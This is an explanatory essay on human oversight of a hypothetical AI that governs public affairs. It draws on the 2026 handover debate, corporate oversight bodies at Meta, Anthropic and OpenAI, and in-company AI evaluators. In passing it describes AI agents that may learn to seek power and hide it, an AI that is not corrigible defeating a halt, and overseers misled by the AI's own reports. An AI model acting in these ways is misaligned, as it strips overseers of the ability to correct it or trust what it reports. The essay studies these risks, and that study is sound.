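# Human Oversight of an AI That Runs Public Affairs: Appointed Overseers, Public Deliberation and Who Checks Them

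## What the proposal is and why overseers need checking

Human oversight of AI means that people can inspect what an AI system does, approve or refuse it, and stop it. Most work on the subject concerns today's systems, but some concerns a world-managing AI, which nobody has built. This would be an AI system, or a group of them, that makes and carries out decisions governing much of public life, from budgets to policing. People who expect such a system disagree about who should have final authority over it. A "handover" is the transfer of final decision-making authority from humans to AI, and "handoverism" is the critics' name for favouring one. Under a middle position, the AI runs public affairs, but appointed overseers can inspect its work and veto or halt it, and a deliberating community supervises the whole arrangement. The overseers need checking too, because they have interests and friends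 of their own and get tired.

### The dispute of November 2026

The question reached the general press in November 2026. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote on X that nobody should be content with a handover of society to AI. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he also wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". Three days later Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Her unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than any person) instead of fighting to keep it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already spoken in favour of human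 agency that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as saying that a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future is "a terrible sales pitch".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day in a long post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* carries in full. He called the charge absurd and the idea of turning governance over to AI terrible. Defenders of autocracy, he argues, have always promised faster and better decisions than democracy can deliver. He doubts the promise, but says that even if it were true, it would not justify giving up legitimacy (the right to rule, as distinct from skill at ruling) or self-determination, and he applies the same reasoning to AI. He also accused some unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about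 human control while selling much the same products.

Earlier remarks by Amodei, which Mills had collected, cast doubt on his denial that he supports AI handover. In February he told *The New York Times* that society would want to turn safety-critical cases over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and order humans around, and he sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Only the last of these comes close to AI governing people. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, still thinks support for handover is a fair inference from Amodei's writing, and finds other Anthropic leaders more explicit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the industry on his blog thezvi, judged the denial consistent with everything he knew Amodei to have said in public. Neither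 judgement settles what Anthropic's staff believe in private, and the Axios report relies on anonymous accounts. The only estimate in circulation is from the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who, according to Williams, put support for handover at 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she published it, so it is best read as an observer's impression.

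Many people who expect a handover to AI do not want one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation a "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people share it because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo met one such person, a laboratory employee, who says in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) that rule by a benevolent AI is not the outcome he prefers, only much better than everyone dying.

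### An AI that does large tasks and an AI that governs

In his reply, Amodei distinguishes AI that does tasks from AI that governs. He has mixed views on automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software, but he rejects having an AI run the world. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, remarks that the industry finds the two questions increasingly hard to keep apart.

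To judge whether an AI is governing, we can ask who has the final word, and over whom. The size or difficulty of its task is little help. An AI may design a drug that no human chemist could have found, but a regulator can still refuse it and a patient can still decline to take it. If an AI decides which drugs a country may sell and nobody can reverse the decision, it is governing, even if that job is easier intellectually, because the decision binds people who never agreed to it and cannot opt out.

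The test gives clear answers for single decisions but works less well for long sequences of them. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball, speaking only for himself, imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any competitor's staff. Human involvement only slows such a company down, so its managers have a strong incentive to give up control. If this happens across the economy, people lose their primacy in it, even though each step only automates a task and no legislature has to vote for a handover.

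AI building AI is another hard case. Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not think Claude could safely build one frontier model after another without real human supervision. Yet according to the company's share-offering documents, as The Straits Times pointed out, Claude made over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. Deciding what the next AI system will be like is closer to choosing a ruler than to carrying out a task such as writing code.

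### Why people want the AI, and why they then want humans above it

The main argument for letting an AI manage the world is competence. Proponents say that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control is irrational or even unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars: when statistics show that the software crashes less than people do, people should drive less. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Cars make millions of similar trips, and everybody agrees that a crash is bad. But a government decides once whether to build a dam, people disagree for decades about whether it was worth it, and there is no identical country without the dam to compare.

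Other reasons for a handover depend less on the AI's merits. Ball predicts that competition will lead to one whether or not it would be good. Mowshowitz knows of no plan for a world with superintelligent AI that avoids a handover and would be better than one, and the only alternative he sees is not to build such AI.

One reason to have humans oversee an AI that seems good is that nobody may be able to tell whether it is. *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) lists five versions of handover set out by the influential blogger Scott Alexander: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. On Teslo's reading, Alexander seems to favour the last, in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that its aims are good, and let it arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo asks how anyone could satisfy themselves of that. Overseers are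 a safeguard in case people misjudge the AI. Amodei gives a different reason, which is that people have a claim to govern themselves even where they do it worse. That reason would still apply if a perfect test showed the AI's character to be good.

These two reasons require different things of an overseer. If overseers are insurance, they need the skill to notice when a very capable system has gone wrong. Overseers who represent self-government need a mandate from the public, and may properly refuse a technically excellent plan because people do not want it. The competence argument weakens both reasons. People who accepted the AI because it decides better than humans will tend to regard each human veto as a probable mistake, so overseers will be under pressure to use the veto less and less.

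### Older forms of the same problem

Plato argued for rule by the competent in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC. His Socrates compares the city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm and ignore the one person who knows how to navigate. Socrates would give power to a small class of guardians after a long education, and forbid them private property so that they couldn't gain from office. When he asks whether guardians may get drunk, his companion Glaucon answers that it would be ridiculous for a guardian to need a guardian. The only check is the ruler's own character. People who would trust an AI once its values are right rely on the same check. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote a sustained critique of rule by guardians.

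"Who will guard the guards themselves?" comes from the Roman poet Juvenal's sixth satire, written early in the second century AD, and is about marriage rather than politics. A husband's friends advise him to lock up his wife and post guards at the door. Juvenal replies with the question and adds that the wife is clever and will begin with the guards. His reply makes a point that the famous question leaves out, which is that anyone being watched has every reason to try to win over the watchers first.

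*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI would all qualify, and a singleton can be good or bad. It makes oversight harder because it has no outside rival that could correct it, so any correction has to come from within.

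The companies took up oversight in practical terms in 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman and two co-founders, proposed an international authority modelled on the nuclear inspectorate that could inspect systems and require audits of any AI project above a certain capability. Its inspectors would have examined AI developers, which is easier than supervising an AI that holds public office. Altman and his co-founders also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds within which AI systems operate, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. There has been little progress on one since. Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that he could imagine some joint governance by a combination of elected governments, and that it would take years. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a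 democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI avatar, as minister for public procurement. According to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, Diella began as a virtual assistant on the state's portal for online services. Rama argued that it would be impartial. He likes to say that Albania is a country of cousins where everybody knows somebody, whereas technology has no friends and accepts no coffees.

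Diella's title suggests a larger role than the job contains. In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), Rama says that the government is delegating only the rapid processing of data to Diella, not the responsibility to govern or take final decisions. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government release, he drew the same line when he presented a new system of centralised purchasing, saying that technology would support every step and decisions would remain human. A year after the appointment, even this supporting role seems to have been partly still to come, though sources differ on the timing. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, while the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen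 nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) has her promising a start within the autumn.

Diella does not have the final word, so it does not govern, and it offers almost no evidence about how an AI would govern. It is better evidence about responsibility. The opposition asked whether the police would arrest the programmer if Diella made a mistake or aided a fraud. A few months later, El País reports, anti-corruption prosecutors put the director of the agency that built Diella and her deputy under house arrest in a case that includes unproven accusations of rigged tenders. Even if an AI has no relatives to favor, the people who build and run it can still favor theirs.

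### Delegation, accountability, capture and regress

In economics, a principal is someone who hands over a task, and an agent is someone who performs it and knows more about it. When a car owner takes a rattling engine to a mechanic, the owner is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. Only the mechanic knows whether the gearbox really needs replacing, and the mechanic earns more if it does. With a world-managing AI, the public is in the car owner's position. Hiring an inspector to check the mechanic's work helps, but the inspector is a second agent, whose work the owner is hardly better able to judge.

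Accountability is the usual remedy. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum, a body to which the actor must answer. It has three parts, which a village sports club can illustrate. The treasurer shows the members the accounts (disclosure). At the annual meeting they ask why she bought the kit from her brother's shop, and she has to give reasons (justification). If the reasons are bad, they can vote her out or make her repay the money (consequences). Without that vote, the meeting would be a formality. With an AI such as Diella, a government could publish the data behind its recommendations, and the AI could produce reasons for them, but it is hard to say what would count as a consequence for it. Consequences have to fall on the people around it or take the form of switching it off.

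An overseer is captured when they serve the party they oversee, or a faction, instead of the public. This can happen without a bribe. A hygiene inspector who eats free at the restaurants he inspects, and hopes one of them will hire his son, will start to overlook violations without deciding to.

Checking the overseers leads to a regress, because their checkers may need checking too. A shopkeeper who suspects her cashier might pay a supervisor to count the till, then doubt the supervisor and pay a bookkeeper to check the counts, with no obvious reason to stop there. Each new checker costs money and can fail just as the last one could, though there are ways to end the chain at a tolerable point.

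### A model arrangement

These problems are easier to trace in a fixed example. The one below is hypothetical, and its design is not necessarily the best.

Under the proposal, an AI governs a country, and a council of nine appointed overseers can veto any of its decisions or halt the system. A citizens' assembly of 150 ordinary people sets the AI's mandate and can dismiss the council. Its members are chosen by sortition, a lottery that organisers usually balance to match the population, and they study and discuss a question before they decide.

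| Body | What it does | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Makes and carries out decisions within the mandate | The council, by veto or halt |
| Council of nine | Inspects, vetoes, halts | The assembly, by dismissal |
| Assembly of 150 | Sets the mandate, judges the council | Nobody, within the model |

Suppose there is a drought. The assembly's mandate requires that every household have drinking water and that regions share losses fairly. The AI plans to cut off irrigation in one valley to supply the capital. The council can read the plan, question it and veto it. If the council lets the plan through and the valley's farmers object, the assembly can call the council's nine members to explain themselves, and can dismiss them if the explanation is poor. So the council is accountable to the assembly in all three of Bovens's senses. The AI is less fully accountable to the council.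 It discloses its plans and gives reasons, but the council can respond only by refusing a plan or shutting the AI down, and that works only if the AI is corrigible, meaning willing to let humans correct it, change its goals or switch it off.

The proposal has two weak points. First, asking who checks the checkers leads to a regress, which the model ends by stipulation (the bottom right cell of the table). Second, the council and the assembly may both learn what is happening in the valley mainly from the AI. If its account of the reservoirs is wrong, the nine council members will approve the plan and the 150 assembly members will find their reasons satisfactory. This would be a correlated failure, in which several checks fail together because they share a cause.

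## Appointed overseers: selection, pay and dismissal

In the model arrangement, nine people can veto anything the AI proposes. Whether they use the veto well depends partly on who picked them, who pays them and who can dismiss them. Governments have long had to settle these questions for judges and central bankers. More recently, technology companies have set up their own overseers, and three of these bodies are useful test cases: Meta's Oversight Board, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the nonprofit board that controls OpenAI.

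### What makes an appointed body independent

A company that nominates its own overseers will tend to choose agreeable people, even if it means well. One remedy is to have one body nominate overseers and another confirm them. The US president nominates the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and the Senate confirms or rejects them, so neither can easily fill the bank with its own favourites. However, seats can stay empty while the two disagree, and candidates with no recorded opinions have an advantage. Another remedy is to let sitting overseers choose their successors. This keeps the company out of the process, but if the first overseers were poorly chosen, they will probably pick more people like themselves.

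A long term frees overseers from having to please whoever decides on their reappointment, especially if nobody can serve twice. But a bad choice also lasts for years, and in a fast-moving field an expert's knowledge becomes outdated. Staggered terms, which end at different times, make a sudden takeover harder. Suppose each member of the council of nine serves nine years and one seat falls vacant each year. A faction that wins control of appointments then has to hold it for at least four years to fill five seats, which is a majority. With six-year terms and three vacancies every two years, the faction needs only two rounds of appointments, two years apart. If all nine serve one-year terms that end together, it needs one round. These figures assume that members serve full terms. Federal Reserve governors have fourteen-year terms, but most leave early, so a president often fills more seats than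 expiring terms alone would open.

Whoever pays the overseers can threaten to stop paying them. A founder can give up that power by putting the money in an irrevocable trust, a fund it cannot take back. But then nobody can cut off funding to an oversight body that has become useless, and the money may run out. Low pay attracts people who are already rich or who keep a second job in the industry they oversee. But overseers who earn far more than they could elsewhere have a strong reason to avoid quarrels that might lose them the post.

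Overseers who can be removed only "for cause" can lose their posts for listed kinds of misconduct, but not for an unpopular decision. This protects them from retaliation, but it also keeps lazy or mistaken overseers in office. It therefore weakens consequences, the third part of accountability in Bovens's sense.

Binding decisions stop the overseen party from ignoring its overseers, but they also make the overseers' mistakes harder to correct. A founder who grants binding power therefore has a reason to limit it to a narrow set of decisions and let overseers only advise on larger ones.

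Whoever can change the charter can undo all of these protections by shortening the overseers' terms or abolishing the body. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her service on Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. Her title alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any pleas for release, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A company similarly binds itself when it agrees not to amend its overseers' charter without their consent. But rules written for one generation of technology may be hard to adapt to the next.

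### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019, after a series of scandals, to review its hardest decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The Oversight Board (2026) describes itself as a body of 20 experts who make binding decisions on individual posts and issue policy recommendations that Meta must respond to. According to the Sun Journal, a panel of five members decides each case and the whole Board then votes on the panel's decision. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cannot overrule the result.

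Under the Board's 2019 charter, Meta chose the first co-chairs and then worked with them to select the other early members. Trustees, who also manage the money, make the formal appointments. Members may serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Amending the charter requires the agreement of the trustees, the Board and Meta, so Meta can block a change but cannot make one alone.

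The Sun Journal reports that Meta put $130 million into an independent trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 to cover six years, and added $150 million three years later, without ever specifying how much it would give in future. Carozza, the Board's co-chair, writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that a further payment into the irrevocable trust secures the Board through 2028. Meta cannot take this money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to pay again, and that possibility matters more as the balance falls. The first payment came to about $22 million a year. To provide that sum indefinitely, at a 4 per cent annual drawdown, Meta would have had to put in roughly $540 million at the start, about four times what it did. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, a digest of an Engadget report, mentions dwindling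 investment in the Board. It also says the Board has taken steps towards working with other companies, which could give it a second source of income, but that Meta has so far declined to move forward.

Meta has a good record of complying with the Oversight Board's rulings on individual cases. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that the company has kept its promise to uphold them. The co-chairs have a stake in that claim, but Meta's defiance of a published ruling would be easy to spot. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who are also Board members, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, and report that Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. The Board has therefore made about three decisions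 a month since its first rulings in January 2021, for platforms with billions of users.

The 75 per cent is harder to interpret because it is the Board's own count, includes partial adoption, and gives a small change to a notification the same weight as a new policy. Some of the changes are substantial. Meta now tells users which rule they broke when it removes a post, and it has a protocol for crises such as wars and contested elections. Still, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that the Board has consistently avoided the hardest questions before it and has offered no meaningful measure of its impact.

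Meta made its most important recent change without asking the Board. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company would end its fact-checking programmes and loosen its rules on what people may say about immigrants and LGBT people. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, a co-chair said the changes came as a surprise. A coalition of more than 250 advocates and organisations then called on the members to resign together, arguing that the Board had no real power. The members replied that they would keep issuing binding decisions and making recommendations that Meta has to answer.

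In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* reports that Meta's Oversight Board urged the company not to treat the notes as a direct replacement, partly because they often rely on the fact-checkers' work. The same month, the Board ruled on two AI-generated videos of real people. Meta had taken down one of them only after the Board got involved, which shows that the power to review cases is useful. But Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* reports that Meta has not agreed to carry out many of the Board's recent recommendations on labelling AI content.

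Meta could get round its overseers on fact-checking without breaking a promise or amending the charter, because it made the decision as a matter of policy, where their views are only advisory. One argument for this arrangement is that binding policy views would let 20 people whom no public elected write the speech rules for much of the world, and Meta would probably never have agreed to create the Board on those terms. The duty to reply in public also makes it a little more awkward for Meta to reject good advice. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, concedes that the Board never has as much access or influence as it would like, and that no other platform has followed Meta's example.

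### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees have a wider power than Meta's overseers, but they use it indirectly. They elect directors to the company's board and do not rule on what Claude may do. According to Yoshino and Lemos, the directors they have appointed now hold a majority. Those directors can replace the chief executive. One advantage is that the trustees do not need to understand each model in detail, since they only have to judge whether the directors are doing their job. The disadvantage is that they can act only through the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance the company's mission against profit, even if the trustees chose them for the sake of the mission.

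The Trust's terms are weaker than its main power suggests. Yoshino and Lemos point out that trustees serve for only one year, that the governing agreement is not public, and that shareholders keep "little-understood powers to override trust decisions". The short terms would matter more if the company decided on reappointments, but when Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it gave that decision to the sitting trustees. Management therefore cannot drop a troublesome trustee, though the other trustees can. Anthropic also disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible precaution against incompetent or captured trustees, but it also lets shareholders remove the body that is supposed to restrain them.

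The company's planned share listing makes this override more important, even if the Trust's terms stay the same. While a company is private, its shareholders are mostly founders, staff and investors who knew about the Trust when they bought in, and a few phone calls may be enough to find out whether a supermajority exists. After a listing, anyone can buy the shares, including funds with no interest in the mission. Scattered owners are harder to organise, which would protect the Trust, but large funds and activist investors are good at organising them, especially if the trustees have just cost shareholders money. Which effect is stronger depends on the percentage required and who holds the voting shares, so outsiders need those details to judge how secure the trustees are.

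In June 2026, Amodei cited the Trust as an example of independent accountability, but said the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. The Trust publishes so little that it is hard for the public to know whether the trustees have ever refused the company anything. Meta's overseers have less power, but anyone can read their rulings and see what happened afterward.

Overseers also need a standard to judge by. Anthropic has written a "constitution" that describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude. Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, finds it heartening and earnest but deeply alarming, and complains that it is about "vibes, not rights". Yoshino and Lemos, her colleagues on Meta's Oversight Board, add that it has no enforcement mechanism. They would prefer standards that a company cannot change for its own convenience, such as the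 international human rights law that the Oversight Board uses. With such a standard, a trustee could more easily show that Anthropic had broken its word.

### How OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman and lost

On paper, OpenAI's directors in 2023 had more power than either of the other two bodies. The nonprofit they ran controlled the company, their duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive. The six directors were Altman, who was the chief executive, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

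That autumn Sutskever, who was also the chief scientist, collected evidence against Altman. He sent fellow directors about seventy pages of internal messages, personnel documents and commentary as disappearing messages, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. In the memos, he accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors and of deceiving them about safety protocols. Toner and McCauley thought the memos confirmed concerns they already had. Toner later complained that the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She also accused Altman of not telling them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and of giving them inaccurate information about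 safety processes.

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave the public and the staff almost no detail. Brockman lost the chair and resigned the same day. Over the weekend investors and employees pressed for Altman's return, but the directors refused and named a new interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the removal. Within five days of the dismissal the two sides agreed that Altman would return and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors.

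The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal. According to 24 Канал's *Удар від своїх*, a Ukrainian account of executives removed by their own colleagues, the firm found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it. The firm also found that the directors had acted hastily and had not let him answer the complaints.

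Better procedure might not have saved the directors. A hearing and a published list of reasons might have kept some of the staff on their side, and Sutskever might not have changed his mind, but the employees had other reasons to revolt. Many of them held a stake in a company whose value seemed to depend on Altman, and Microsoft had offered them a way to carry on the same work under him elsewhere. Even with complete evidence, the directors would have faced the same threat of a mass departure. We cannot tell from a single episode whether poor procedure or these other reasons mattered more, but it does show that the power to dismiss is weak if the people who do the work can leave together and take the organisation's value with them.

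Something similar may have happened at the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026. *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up*, an opinion column in Mint, compares Nvidia's directors, who removed Huang as chief executive and soon brought him back, with OpenAI's directors in 2023. It also hints that his loyalty to President Trump helped him. If the columnist is right, the weakness is not limited to nonprofit boards, since Nvidia is an ordinary listed company.

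### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI rebuilt its oversight after 2023. In May 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee that at first included its chief executive, Sam Altman, and four months later it made the committee independent of management. The committee and the full board gained the authority to delay a model's release until they were satisfied about its safety. A restructuring in October 2025 turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors. The power to delay a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because it gives staff and investors much less reason to revolt.

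The public cannot easily tell how often the committee uses this power. According to a commentary in Just Security, the committee's decisions are not public, and it did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, although former employees and others had urged caution. The committee may have had good reasons to allow the features, but outsiders cannot check them.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, which he puts at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He calls these numbers subjective beliefs. He argues that AI systems that can do all of AI research might improve themselves quickly, perhaps producing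 more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in almost a decade. Companies also train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is real.

He does not believe that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He says that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Overseers rarely tell the public not to take their presence as reassurance, and his doing so fits poorly with the secrecy of the committee's decisions. His public candour gives him some leverage, because people would notice if he resigned.

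Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, until 2024. He has helped to oversee two rival companies, which suggests that few people have both the technical knowledge and the willingness to do the job. Overseers drawn from a small circle are more likely to share friends and blind spots.

Overseers also depend on employees to tell them what is happening. In 2023, much of the case against Altman came from Sutskever, who worked at the company. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers in October 2026. The researchers say their treatment will make others afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI defends the dismissals. Whoever is right, the committee's work is harder if employees think they will lose their jobs for speaking up.

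### What this means for the council of nine

| | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's nonprofit board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Binding rulings on single posts, advice on policy | Elects a majority of the company's directors | Appoints the company's directors; its committee can delay releases |
| Who chose the members | Meta and the first co-chairs, with formal appointment by trustees | Anthropic at first, then sitting trustees | Sitting directors |
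| How others can get round it | Meta decides policy without it | A supermajority of shareholders can change its powers | In 2023, staff and Microsoft forced a change of directors |
| What the public sees | Rulings, and Meta's replies | Very little | Very little of the committee's decisions |

The council should probably publish its decisions with reasons, as Meta's overseers do, but have broader binding power. The binding rulings of Meta's overseers cover individual posts, and a veto on cutting off one valley's irrigation in the drought would be similarly narrow. The AI's general rule for deciding which regions lose water first affects far more people, so the veto has to cover that rule too. Otherwise the AI could comply with every veto and still set water policy by itself.

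Neither the AI nor the company that built it should nominate council members. A separate committee could propose candidates for the assembly of 150 to confirm, and nine-year terms with one vacancy a year would slow a takeover of the council. Someone has to read the applications, though, and if the committee asks the AI to draw up a shortlist, the AI is in effect doing the nominating.

A government run by the AI would draw up the national budget, including the salaries of the nine people who can halt it, which is a problem that none of the companies has faced. An irrevocable trust large enough to last without top-ups would prevent open threats to their income. But the fund's value would depend on an economy that the AI manages, and the trust would protect the overseers only if courts outside the AI's control could enforce its terms against the government.

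Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause. The model arrangement makes the council more accountable by letting the assembly dismiss all of it, but the assembly might use that power in haste during the drought. Suppose the council vetoes the plan to save the capital and the taps there run dry. Many of the 150 assembly members, whom the lottery matched to the population, live in the capital and may want to sack the council that week. Requiring written reasons and a hearing first would slow them down, and would avoid the haste for which reviewers criticised OpenAI's directors. However, a captured council would keep its powers during the delay. A reasonable compromise might be to let the assembly remove single members only for misconduct, and the whole council only after a hearing and by a two-thirds vote.

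OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that a council with sound rules on selection, pay and dismissal could still be forced to back down. If it halted the AI, hospitals and water companies that had come to rely on it would want it back within days, much as OpenAI's staff wanted Sam Altman back after the board fired him. They would have a stronger case than the staff did, because they might be unable to operate without the AI, whereas OpenAI's employees had an offer of jobs at Microsoft.

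The comparison with companies also overstates the council's influence. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI operate among courts, journalists, regulators and competitors, and a company that ignores its overseers risks its reputation with all of them. An AI that governs a country might face few such outsiders, and it might not try to protect its reputation unless its makers had trained it to.

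## What overseers can see and understand

A council with secure terms and pay can still approve a disastrous plan if its members do not know what the plan will do. In the drought, they can stop the AI from wrongly cutting off the valley only if records of the reservoir levels and the AI's reasons exist and reach them, they understand the records and notice the error before the canals close, and their veto takes effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, group such tasks into monitoring and intervening, and add that overseers need the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to change it. Oversight creates only an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

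A chain of conditions like this fails more often than any single condition in it. If each of the five holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five hold only 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Perfect records would raise that to 66 per cent. In practice several conditions can fail together, so these figures are only an illustration.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

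The nearest existing equivalent to the council's right to inspect is the access AI companies give outside evaluators, who until recently mostly tested models before release. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside the companies. Under Amodei's terms for Anthropic, described in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding for being unfavourable. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access".

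In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can demand redactions within categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

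OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people inside the company for four months. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

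| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Approved staff, and restrictions on publishing what they say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
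| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says they fall well short of Altman's promise. He points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's rule on conversations shows how a limit on access also limits what the public learns. Apollo can publish what an employee tells its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the deal.

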